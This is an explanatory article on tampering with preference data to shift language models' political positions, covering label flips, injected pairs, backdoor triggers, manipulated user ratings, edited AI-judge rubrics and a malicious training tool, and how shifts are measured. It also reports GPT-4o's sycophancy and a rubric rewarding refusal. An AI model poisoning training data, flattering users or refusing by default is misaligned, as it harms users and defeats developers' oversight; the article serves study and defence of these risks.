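# Shifting a language model's political and social positions by tampering with preference data

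## What is preference data, and how does it shape a model's positions?

Preference data records which of two answers to a prompt a judge liked better. Each record, called a preference pair, contains the prompt, both answers, and a label marking the preferred one. Companies and researchers who build language models collect thousands or millions of these pairs and use them late in training to turn a model that can produce text into an assistant whose answers people find useful.

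Suppose the prompt asks whether a country should take in more refugees. One answer makes the humanitarian and economic case for admitting more. The other argues for admitting fewer, pointing to housing and public services. A judge reads both and labels the first as preferred. Training on that pair makes answers like the first slightly more likely and answers like the second slightly less likely. If someone reverses the label without changing either answer, training has the opposite effect and shifts the model slightly toward arguing for fewer refugees.

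One pair in a large dataset has little effect, but enough reversed labels on one issue can change the model's stance, meaning the side its answers take. Tampering means deliberately changing preference data to alter the trained model, which researchers mostly call poisoning. The mechanism works the same way in either political direction.

### From pretrained model to assistant

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The resulting pretrained model continues whatever text it receives. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how two models responded to the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and facts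 about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, answered in two sentences and stopped.

Developers turn a pretrained model into an assistant in stages. They first use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on prompts paired with good answers so that it learns to imitate those answers token by token. They then use preference training, which trains the model on comparisons between whole answers. These comparisons include examples of what to avoid, which supervised fine-tuning lacks.

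OpenAI's InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT, set the pattern for later models. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for collecting preferences and 31,000, without human labels, for the final stage of reinforcement learning. A team of about 40 contractors did the labelling, ranking between four and nine answers per prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, so a modest number of prompts produced many comparisons.

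A model already has positions before preference training starts. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, classified models' answers as supporting, neutral or opposing at many points during training. When they fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38 within the first tenth of the training steps. When they fine-tuned the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic instruction dataset, the probability of a neutral answer hardly changed, but the average probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. Neither dataset was designed to teach a view on immigration. Preference training starts from the positions the model has after fine-tuning, whether or not the preference data has been tampered with.

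### Turning labels into scores

A label records only which answer won. To train on it, developers need numbers, and the usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score and that a judge's choice is a noisy reading of the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

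Here P is the chance that a judge picks A, r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and exp is the exponential function. The symbol σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, P is 50 percent. If A leads by one point, P is 73 percent, and if A leads by two, P is 88 percent. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding five points to both doesn't change it.

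A reward model is a model that produces such scores. Developers usually make one by taking a language model and fitting it with a new final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for answer y to prompt x. They train it on the preference pairs by minimising this loss, averaged over the dataset:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

y⁺ is the answer labeled the winner, and y⁻ is the other answer. The expression inside σ is the reward model's current score for y⁺ minus its score for y⁻. The loss shrinks as this difference grows, and it is large when the reward model scores y⁻ higher.

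In a single training step, a label that contradicts what the reward model has learned changes the scores more than a label that confirms it. Suppose the reward model already scores the pro-refugee answer two points above the restrictive one. An honest label preferring the pro-refugee answer produces a loss of 0.13, and the training step barely changes the scores. Reversing that label raises the loss to 2.13 and pushes the scores about seven times as strongly in the opposite direction.

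A handful of reversed labels still can't outweigh the majority, because the labels' opposing pushes balance when the predicted chance matches the proportion of labels. If 70 of 100 labels on such pairs favour the pro-refugee answer, a reward model free to fit them gives that answer a lead of log(70/30), or about 0.85 points. If only 30 do, the other answer gets the same lead. On a political question, the reward model is therefore close to a tally of the labels, extended to answers similar to those it has seen.

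### PPO, DPO and the reference model

The classic way to use the scores is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. The language model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity it maximises is the average, over prompts and over the model's own answers, of

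r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

The first term is the reward-model score. In the second, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is that probability for the reference model, the model before preference training. The logarithm is zero where the two probabilities are equal and grows as the trained model's probability rises above the reference model's. Its average over the trained model's own answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The number β (beta) sets how strongly training penalises this difference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only for answers like those it trained on, and without a penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring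 answers.

β matters more for political balance than its role as a technical setting would suggest. The best achievable model under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Take the 70-to-30 labels again, and a reference model equally likely to argue either side. With β at 1, the odds in the trained model come out at 7 to 3, the same as in the labels. With β at 0.1 they come out at 7/3 to the tenth power, roughly 4,800 to 1. Real training stops well short of that optimum. Still, a low β tends to turn a majority among the labels into something near unanimity in the answers. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, used 0.1 for most of their tampering experiments, and when they varied it they found that lower values made the model easier to corrupt. (Their target was harmful behaviour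 in general; they did not test political stance.)

In practice, models trained on lopsided labels do become more lopsided than the labels themselves. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models on controlled mixtures of Democratic-majority and Republican-majority answers to survey questions. When the models answered directly, their answers to questions covered by the training data leaned further toward the mixture's dominant party than the mixture did, under all five training sequences tested. One of those sequences was supervised fine-tuning alone, which has no β, so β cannot be the only cause.

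Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that if the reward determines the best model, one can run the formula backwards and read the reward off the model. The reward for an answer is then β · log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Because Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, that extra term cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

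loss = −log σ( β · log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β · log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] )

The symbols are the same as before. For each answer, the ratio compares its probability under the trained model with its probability under the reference model. The loss falls as the preferred answer's ratio rises relative to the other answer's. Rafailov and colleagues show that each training step raises the probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻. The change is larger the more wrongly the model currently orders the pair. Swapping the label exchanges y⁺ and y⁻ in every term. Under DPO, the reversed label acts directly on the language model, whereas under PPO it acts through the reward model's scores.

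Preference training on ordinary data mostly has little effect on a model's politics. Bhatia and colleagues ran both methods on UltraFeedback, a widely used open preference dataset. DPO changed stance probabilities on abortion, immigration and climate change by at most 0.13. PPO raised the probability of support by 0.05 on abortion, 0.11 on immigration and 0.20 on climate change. The researchers describe the changes as minimal, which seems fair except for the 0.20 rise. They suggest that the two answers in an ordinary pair usually take much the same side, so the label carries information about quality and style but almost none about values. The answers have to differ in stance to shift the model's stance, so reversing the label on an ordinary pair would probably make the model's writing a little worse and leave its politics unchanged.

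### LoRA

Either method can update every weight in the model, which takes a lot of memory for a large model. The most common way to avoid this is low-rank adaptation, introduced in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021). It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA and training changes only B and A. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is the number of independent directions in which BA can change the layer's output. At the width the paper reports for GPT-3, 12,288, a square matrix has about 151 million entries, while B and A at rank 8 have about 197,000 in total. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough for the tasks they tried, and that LoRA could cut the number of trained parameters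 by a factor of 10,000. LoRA works with any training objective, including DPO and PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues used it at rank 8 in their tampering experiments.

### Preference training in 2025 and 2026

InstructGPT's three-step recipe is now part of much longer ones. Tülu 3, released in late 2024 with its full recipe, used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning and about a million preference pairs, then a short round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Reinforcement learning on such tasks became a larger part of training with the reasoning models of 2025. DeepSeek trained R1 with large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems and added reward models trained on preferences near the end, for general use. By 2026, several developers were training a set of specialist models and distilling them into one; Lambert counts nine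 specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Leading companies do not publish their complete recipes.

Preference labels now come from AI models as well as people. Lambert puts the cost of one human label at a dollar or more, and of one AI label at less than a cent. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model receives a prompt, two answers and one or more principles from a written list, and picks the better answer. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which states how its models should behave, and has used its written policies to train reasoning models. Since late 2024, developers have also had AI judges score answers against rubrics, which are checklists written for a particular prompt.

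Lambert's general rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but systematically biased. The claim about human labels looks doubtful for politics, to the extent that a small labelling team can lean one way. The claim about AI labels clearly applies to politics, since the wording of one principle given to the AI judge can tilt every label it produces on an issue. Nobody outside the companies knows how they balance human and AI labels. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

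### Flips, injections and triggers

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) review earlier attacks and distinguish a few basic forms of tampering with this data. A flip reverses the label of an existing pair and leaves its text alone. An injection adds new pairs, usually with at least one answer written for the attack. Ordinary pairs seldom set one political side against the other, so an attacker trying to shift a model's stance has few relevant disagreements to exploit by flipping labels, but can inject pairs that contain new ones.

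A trigger is a word or phrase in the prompt that switches on the tampered behaviour, and an attack that uses one is a backdoor. A trigger can be combined with a flip or an injection. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested attacks that only reversed the labels of preference pairs, and backdoors that also added a trigger to the end of the prompt. The backdoors needed far less data. Many of the small percentages in this literature come from backdoors, so they may understate the data needed to make a model give every user a slanted answer about immigration, which has to work without a trigger.

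Some attacks fit neither form neatly. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) took existing pairs, had another language model rewrite the preferred answer to mention a chosen subject, and added a trigger to the prompt. Two of their four subjects were "Trump" and "Immigration". They counted how often the trained model mentioned the subject, which doesn't show whether the model was for it, against it or neither.

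### Why a contested issue is an unusual target

Most labelling errors can be checked against a right answer, as when a label favours the wrong total for a sum. Lambert points out that even in everyday preference data, the chosen answer is only better than the one beside it, and both may be wrong. Questions about abortion or immigration have no answer key. Liu and colleagues took a set of questions drawn from Pew Research Center surveys and kept only the 200 on which Democratic and Republican majorities gave different answers. For each of these questions, either label is one that a large part of the American public would give in good faith.

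Honest annotators often disagree, even on less contentious matters. OpenAI screened its InstructGPT labellers and gave them detailed instructions, but they still agreed with one another only 72.6 percent of the time. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) attributes such disagreement to reasonable differences, such as how much detail a reader wants and whether a refusal was warranted. Disagreement about political material is harder to remove. *Whose Ground is More Truth?* (2026) separates disagreement that clearer instructions or better examples could remove from disagreement that stems from who the annotators are, which no redesign will remove, though it treats the boundary as gradual. Even trained coders in political science differ systematically, and their differences affect estimates of parties' positions.

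So a flipped label on the refugee pair looks the same in the data as an honest label from someone who wants fewer refugees admitted, or more if the original judge preferred the restrictive answer. One remedy is to discard disputed pairs, and NVIDIA excluded samples with high disagreement from HelpSteer2, an open preference dataset. On a contested issue, though, this discards sincere differences of opinion along with any tampering, and it requires several judges per pair.

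There is also no correct position to restore after tampering. Researchers measure a shift against a clean-trained model, which is the same model trained in the same way on untampered data, and that model has a stance too. Part of that stance comes from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and part from whoever supplied the labels. A labelling team that leans left or right can unintentionally shift a model just as a tamperer would. Telling the two apart requires knowing where the preference pairs came from, and Fu and colleagues note that a model's owner usually lacks the full history of its preference data.

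## Who could tamper with preference data, and by what route?

A user or contractor writes the prompt for a preference pair, a model usually writes the two answers, and a person or an AI judge labels them. The record then goes into a dataset, often with pairs from other sources, and training software reads that dataset. The people at each stage can change different parts of the record, and some have access to far more records than others.

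| Who | What they can change | Which pairs they reach |
|---|---|---|
| Paid annotator | The label | Their own share of the work |
| Chatbot user | The prompt and the rating, and the answer only by steering the model | Their own conversations |
| Author of an AI judge's instructions | The label | Every pair the judge labels |
| Publisher of an open dataset | Prompt, answers and label | The whole dataset, in every project that uses it |
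| Maker of a training tool | Prompt, answers and label | Every dataset that users load into the tool |
| Developer's staff | Whatever their permissions allow | Up to the whole dataset |

### Paid annotators

Annotators tamper with preference data when they report preferences they don't hold in order to move the model further than their honest labels would. An annotator who sincerely wants more or less immigration and labels accordingly is doing the job. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists ideological motives, inattention and the way platforms select their contractors among the reasons labels may be unreliable.

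Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, worked out what an annotator could gain by misreporting their preferences. They call a training method strategyproof if no annotator can get a model more to their liking by misreporting, whatever the other annotators do. They proved that two recent methods for combining several people's preferences are not strategyproof.

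One of their examples has two annotators and two possible answers, which differ on two features. In a political version, the first feature is how strongly an answer argues for admitting refugees, and the second is how fully it covers the costs to housing and services. Annotator 1 cares only about the first feature and annotator 2 only about the second. A mixed answer scores ½ on both, while a one-sided answer scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. If both annotators report honestly, training selects the mixed answer because its total value is higher (1 against ¾). If annotator 1 instead pretends to dislike any mention of costs, the mixed answer's total falls to ½ and the one-sided answer's stays at ¾, so training selects the one-sided answer, which annotator 1 prefers. Annotator 2 could lie in the same way to get an answer that dwells on costs.

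In the worst case, a single strategic annotator can make the resulting model almost arbitrarily bad for everyone else by exaggerating a preference about a feature the others don't care about. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k annotators, any strategyproof method, meaning one that gives annotators no incentive to lie, can end up with as little as 1/k of the achievable benefit to the group. The proof uses a classic result that a voting rule nobody can game either follows one fixed voter or only chooses between two fixed options. As a compromise, they propose estimating each annotator's preferences separately and taking the median on every feature, so that exaggerating beyond the median gains little. The remaining incentive to lie shrinks as each annotator supplies more labels. These results are theoretical and apply to reward functions much simpler than a neural network, and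 the method needs a record of which annotator gave which label.

Ordinary preference training pools everyone's labels. Each label records only which answer an annotator picked, not how strongly they preferred it, but annotators can still exaggerate their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds that pooled training resists manipulation if annotators always pick the answer they prefer, however slight the preference. The Bradley-Terry model instead treats choices as probabilistic, so someone with a mild preference might pick a pro-refugee answer 60 times in 100. A strategic annotator with the same preference can pick it all 100 times and appear to have a strong one. The same paper describes the combined effect as a weighted average over annotators, which suggests that one person in a team of 40, the size of OpenAI's team for InstructGPT,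 has limited influence. That influence would grow if the developer sent political prompts to only a few specialists.

### Users who rate answers

Chatbot companies also train on ratings from the public. A thumbs-up rates one answer, while a preference pair compares two. Developers can pair the rated answer with another answer to the same prompt, or use a method such as Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which trains on single answers marked good or bad. Users choose their prompts and ratings but can't write the answers. This looks like a strong safeguard, because users can only reward what the model already produces.

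Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed how a user could get a model to produce a false statement and then reward it. Their hypothetical user asks the model to flip a coin and reply with one of two statements, for instance that a "wag" (a species the researchers made up) is an animal from the African jungle or that no such species exists. The user gives a thumbs-up when the model replies with the false statement. The coin flip matters because the model has to produce the false statement fairly often for the user to reward it, but if the model produced it every time, the reward would teach it almost nothing. GPT-5 gave the unwanted statement in 43 percent of trials, and two smaller open models did so in 47 and 68 percent.

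The researchers built a training set of 2,000 examples to imitate this behaviour. A tenth of them had been tampered with, and the rest came from UltraFeedback. They trained Zephyr 7B, an open model, using KTO and LoRA, then asked it multiple-choice questions about wags with no coin flip in the prompt. The model chose the false statement 5 percent of the time before the attack and 51 percent of the time after it. When the rated prompts also included the question itself, the figure after the attack was 65 percent. The model's score on a short general-knowledge benchmark hardly changed, so a developer watching only that score would not have noticed the attack. The researchers also wrote false records directly into the dataset, which an ordinary user can't do, and the model then chose the falsehood 97 percent of the time.

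False financial news gave similar results. The model's preference for the false headlines rose from 34 percent to about 81 percent, and it still reached 73 percent with 100 tampered examples among 10,000 ordinary ones. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of tampered examples matters more than their share, because ordinary feedback is mostly about other things and doesn't counteract them. That explanation may apply less to abortion or immigration, where many other users could be rating answers on the same issue, some favoring each side.

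Multiple-choice tests make the attack easier because the false statement is already among the options. A chatbot user asking about refugees would get an open-ended answer, and the attack mostly failed on open-ended answers. With up to 5,000 examples, as many as 40 percent of them tampered, the model went back to its old answers about wags and financial news. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them tampered, it repeated the falsehood in 16 percent of its answers. The exception was insecure programming. With 2,000 examples, a tenth of them tampered, the model left out a standard security check in 60 percent of its code. The researchers suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it believe something new. If they are right, a political stance, which they did not test, may be more like the insecure code than the false claim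 about wags, because a language model already knows the arguments on both sides.

The effect was also much weaker under DPO. Hillel and colleagues repeated the wag experiment with the same 2,000 examples, 10 percent of them tampered, and changed only the training method. They report the false choice in 11 percent of multiple-choice questions and 5 percent of open-ended answers. KTO gave 51 to 65 percent on multiple choice, so the results are not comparable there, although the paper describes them that way. It is also unclear whether 11 percent is the rate after training or the increase over the untrained model. If it is the rate, the rise over the 5 percent baseline is only six points. The DPO run shows that the attack is not confined to KTO, but it is weak evidence that a single user can reshape a model trained on pairs.

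One person could not contribute anywhere near 1% of a large chatbot's ratings, unless the company trains on only a small selection of them. A coordinated group could contribute more. Companies can also give users' ratings different weights. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes using performance gaps between models to filter and weight the choices of unvetted users. Such a filter would probably catch careless raters more easily than careful ones with a political aim.

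Ordinary user ratings can probably shift a model's behaviour even when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which the company finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also believes user ratings probably amplified the shift, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

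The update had done well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Late on the following Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on the Monday it started a full rollback. The episode shows that public ratings reached the training of a leading model, and that a broad change in behaviour could get past the tests used at the time. It is weaker evidence of what attackers could do, because the ratings came from the mass of users, who all leaned the same way without trying to, and OpenAI names the ratings as only one of several causes.

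### Whoever writes an AI judge's instructions

When an AI model (the "judge") labels preference data, a person who edits its instructions (the "rubric") can affect as many labels as an entire annotation team could. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an edit could pass a routine check and still distort the labels. Developers commonly check a judge by comparing its labels with human ones on a benchmark, then use it on other material. The researchers had a language model rewrite the judge's rubric over several rounds. They kept the versions that did as well as the original on the benchmark, then chose the one that agreed least with human labels on a second set of response pairs.

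In the most extreme case, for harmlessness, the judge's agreement with human labels fell from 82.6 to 54.7 percent on the second set but rose slightly on the benchmark, from 68.6 to 70.6 percent. The largest fall for helpfulness was 9.5 points. Reading the rubrics didn't expose the problem either, because both human and AI evaluators preferred the edited rubrics to the originals in blind comparisons. The edits changed which qualities counted most. For example, one favoured very short answers, and another treated refusing to engage as the safest choice.

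Ding and colleagues then used the labels to train models with DPO. On the second set of prompts, an independent AI judge preferred the model trained on the edited rubric's labels to one trained on the original rubric's labels in only 40 to 42 percent of comparisons. The distortion therefore carried over to the trained model, though in weaker form. The experiments covered helpfulness and harmlessness, not politics. A political version would seem easier in one respect, because a benchmark has no correct label on immigration to check against. The judge also produces the slanted label itself, so there is no earlier, unslanted label to compare it with.

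### Dataset publishers and training tools

Publishers of open preference datasets can alter any of the data before release. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, object that earlier attacks often assume access to the whole preference dataset, which a real attacker may not have. A publisher does have that access. A few datasets are also reused often. For example, Bhatia and colleagues, Hillel and colleagues, and Ding and colleagues all used UltraFeedback. Injection experiments on public datasets, such as those of Fu and colleagues, in effect give the researcher the same access as a publisher.

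Entezami and Naseh looked at a later point of attack, the training software. Many developers use free tools such as TRL, which had more than eight million downloads by early 2025. In the attack they propose, a malicious tool contains a classifier, a small model that recognises material on a chosen topic. When a user loads a preference dataset, the classifier picks out the pairs on that topic, and the tool flips some or all of their labels before training the reward model. The tool leaves datasets on other subjects unchanged, so it seems to work normally for most people.

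The researchers tried this on 6,192 pairs from HH-RLHF, an open dataset from Anthropic. About a quarter of the pairs contained hate speech, which the imagined user wanted to train a model to avoid. The researchers flipped 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of those pairs, or roughly 6 to 25 percent of the whole dataset. They then trained two small reward models and used PPO to train three versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

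Flipping every on-topic label lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.7 to 59.1 percent and the other's from 66.7 to 63.4 percent. Flipping a quarter of them lowered accuracy by only one or two points, which a user could easily attribute to chance. The language models changed more visibly. Their answers generally scored lower on a reward model trained on the untouched data, even with a quarter of the on-topic pairs flipped. The pattern varied between models, and the largest GPT-2 responded differently from the smaller two. All three had fewer than a billion parameters, and one reward model's scores are a rough measure of behaviour. The experiment demonstrates what such a tool could do, but the researchers had not discovered one in use.

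This attack would be harder to use on politics than on hate speech. The user's labels on hate speech presumably lean one way, so reversing them all trains the reward model to lean the other way. Labels on refugees may be divided. If most favour the pro-refugee answer, flipping them all shifts the model toward restriction, but if they are evenly split, it leaves the model's stance unchanged. A tool meant to push a model in a chosen political direction would have to identify which side each answer takes, which is harder than identifying the topic. The user does have one advantage over this attacker, an original copy of the data.

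### Staff, and a developer's own choices

Employees may be able to use any of these routes, depending on what their company lets them edit without a second person's approval. They can also influence a dataset without changing any records, by deciding whose labels to keep. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied honest but inconsistent annotators in two datasets. For 18.6 percent of prompts, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful. They wanted to improve measurement, but the size of the change suggests how much an employee could alter the majority labels by removing annotators selectively and describing it as quality control.

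xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has had the clearest known case of an insider changing a chatbot's political output. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa on the social network X. The company said that an employee had made an unauthorized change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, Newsday (2025) reported. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI admitted that the change had circumvented its review process for prompts. The employee had edited Grok's system prompt, not its preference data. The public noticed almost at once, and xAI could undo the change by restoring the text.

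Tampering differs from a developer's own decision to give a model certain values, even when the two have the same effect on its answers. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* reported, based on internal documents, that xAI had told Grok's annotators to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". According to Snoswell's *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, xAI also told them in these documents that Grok should not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, or claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they don't. These instructions came from the company responsible for the model, so they are not tampering. The same would be true if a company told its annotators to look out for right-wing talking points.

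Tampering differs from a developer's own policy in whether the person who chose the slant had the authority to do so. An authorised policy may still be undisclosed, and the public learned of xAI's annotator instructions through a leak. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec and xAI publishes Grok's system prompts, so outsiders can at least argue about those. A user who sees only the answers cannot tell an authorised slant from an unauthorised one.

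Even a developer with full control may not get the politics it wants. In 2025, The New York Times put questions from an ideology survey to successive versions of Grok. According to FlowingData's (2025) summary of the test, by July 11 xAI's updates had moved the answers to more than half the questions to the right, especially on government and the economy, and about a third to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

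### What has happened in practice

None of the papers and news reports on these routes describes a real case of someone tampering with preference data to change a model's politics. The Grok incident of May 2025 involved an insider but a different mechanism. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016, was open to the public, and Snoswell blames its racist output on poor safeguards and manipulation by users. However, Tay long predates today's kind of preference training. The lack of reported cases is only weak reassurance, because outsiders cannot inspect the companies' preference data.

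The people known to be working on chatbots' political answers in 2026 use an easier route than tampering with preference data. Chatbots now search the web before answering questions about current events, so campaigns edit the pages they read. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) follows Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic primary candidate for Missouri's legislature. A chatbot had recommended Lloyd's opponent, citing her focus on small businesses. Lloyd added a question-and-answer page to his website on the advice of a tool from a progressive group, and the chatbot's answer then changed in his favour. Caucus AI, a company co-founded by the former chief analytics officer of Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, found that new text on Wikipedia could reach a chatbot's answer in about 12 minutes. The public-affairs firm Dewey Square found that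 far-right websites had been made easier for AI tools to read than centre-left ones.

A site need not be partisan to gain this kind of influence. Duncan and Schaul (2026), in *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*, asked chatbots for a voters' guide for an address in each of the 3,100 US counties. ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief, a one-man site compiled with AI and designed partly for chatbots, in 22 percent of its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75 percent. The reporters found many errors on the site, one of which Copilot repeated. They do not call the site partisan, and its founder told them he strives for accuracy.

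Editing a web page requires no access to training and works within minutes. But it leaves a citation that a reader or reporter can follow, and the effect lasts only while the chatbot keeps using the page. After Duncan and Schaul shared their results with OpenAI, ChatGPT's use of the Ballot Brief fell to 4 percent. An attacker who tampers with preference data has to wait for the next round of training and can't be sure it will include the tampered records. If those records are used, the slant becomes part of the model's weights and appears in its answers without a source. To remove it, the developer has to retrain the model or return to an earlier version.

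## How do researchers measure a change in a model's position?

Studies of political tampering and political bias count at least five different things as a shift. The table applies each to refugees.

| Measure | Example of a change | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions | The model brings up refugees more often | Whether it is for or against admitting them |
| Sentiment | It writes more warmly about a pro-refugee politician | Which policy it supports |
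| Stance | More of its answers argue for admitting fewer refugees | Whether its other positions moved |
| Left-right position | Its average over many issues moves right | Which issues moved |
| Refusal | It declines to take a side more often | Which side it takes when it does answer |

Fu and colleagues' counts of "Trump" and "Immigration" measure how often the words appear. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that analysed the sentiment of limericks models wrote about politicians. The sentiment of a limerick about a senator does not indicate the model's position on an issue such as abortion.

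A model's overall average score can barely move even when its answers to some users change a great deal. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran the same scripted conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. A judge model scored the answers from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). With every refusal counted as a 5, the overall average fell only from 5.10 to 4.72. But when Grok took a position, its average score with strongly liberal users fell from 9.24 to 4.41. Grok also took a position in 33 percent of its replies to moderately conservative users, up from 13 percent. Some of these averages rest on a few dozen answers, and outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended the change.

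### Questionnaires with fixed answers

The Political Compass is an online test with 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose one of four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test places them on an economic left-right axis and a libertarian-authoritarian axis. Researchers like it because it is short and produces two numbers.

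*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) is the main critique of the Political Compass Test. It found 12 studies that had given the test to language models, 10 of which used prompts meant to make the model pick an option. Without such prompts, Zephyr 7B and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and the highest rate of valid answers among the ten models was 76 percent. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, 63 argued both sides and only 6 were refusals. Forcing a choice therefore often produces a one-sided answer where the model would otherwise have argued both sides.

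Small changes in wording also changed the results. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" each proposition, its position moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), where negative numbers mean left and libertarian. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own 2020 chart. Across ten wordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions. But its position always stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant, so the test may be adequate for finding a model's rough direction but poor at detecting a small shift.

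*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test as a consistent and tractable basis for large comparisons, though it concedes that fixed options miss the richness of open-ended answers. It also cites evidence that models lean the same way across different questionnaires. This defence works best when researchers give two models identical prompts, as tampering studies can. However, results that agree across questionnaires may not match those from other instruments. Timoneda cites a 2026 study by Joel Barmettler in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums.

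### Open-ended answers and voting records

A more natural test lets the model answer in its own words and uses a second model, the judge, to classify the answer. For *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) wrote 105 test prompts on economic and social issues. They trained left-leaning and right-leaning versions of both GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model, kept the originals as controls, and collected 105 answers per prompt from each of the six models. The judge sorted each answer into one of four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

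They analysed the results with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the properties of the respondents and of the questions together. Its first stage concerns only whether a model declines to answer question i:

P(decline) = σ( αᵢ(θ − βᵢ) )

Here θ is a score for the whole model, and σ is the logistic function again. The number βᵢ is the score at which a model is as likely to decline question i as to answer it, and αᵢ sets how sharply the question separates models with different scores. A second stage estimates the left-right lean from the remaining answers, so a refusal doesn't count as a moderate opinion. Wachter and colleagues conclude that ordinary models often avoid ideological questions. They warn that adding a "maybe" option wouldn't solve the problem, because researchers studying human respondents have found middle options ambiguous. They also object that studies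 using a judge model, including PoliTune (2024), often fail to validate it.

Researchers can place models on the same scale as people by comparing their votes and survey answers. Aldahoul and colleagues asked 43 models to vote on 1,221 measures from the US Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer 46 questions from a national election survey. Most models looked moderate overall, but largely because strongly partisan positions on different topics cancelled out. The same model could be to the left of strong Democrats on one topic and to the right of strong Republicans on another. Such an average can easily hide tampering. If a test weights eight issues equally, a two-point shift on immigration alone moves the average by a quarter of a point.

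### How much the answer depends on the conversation

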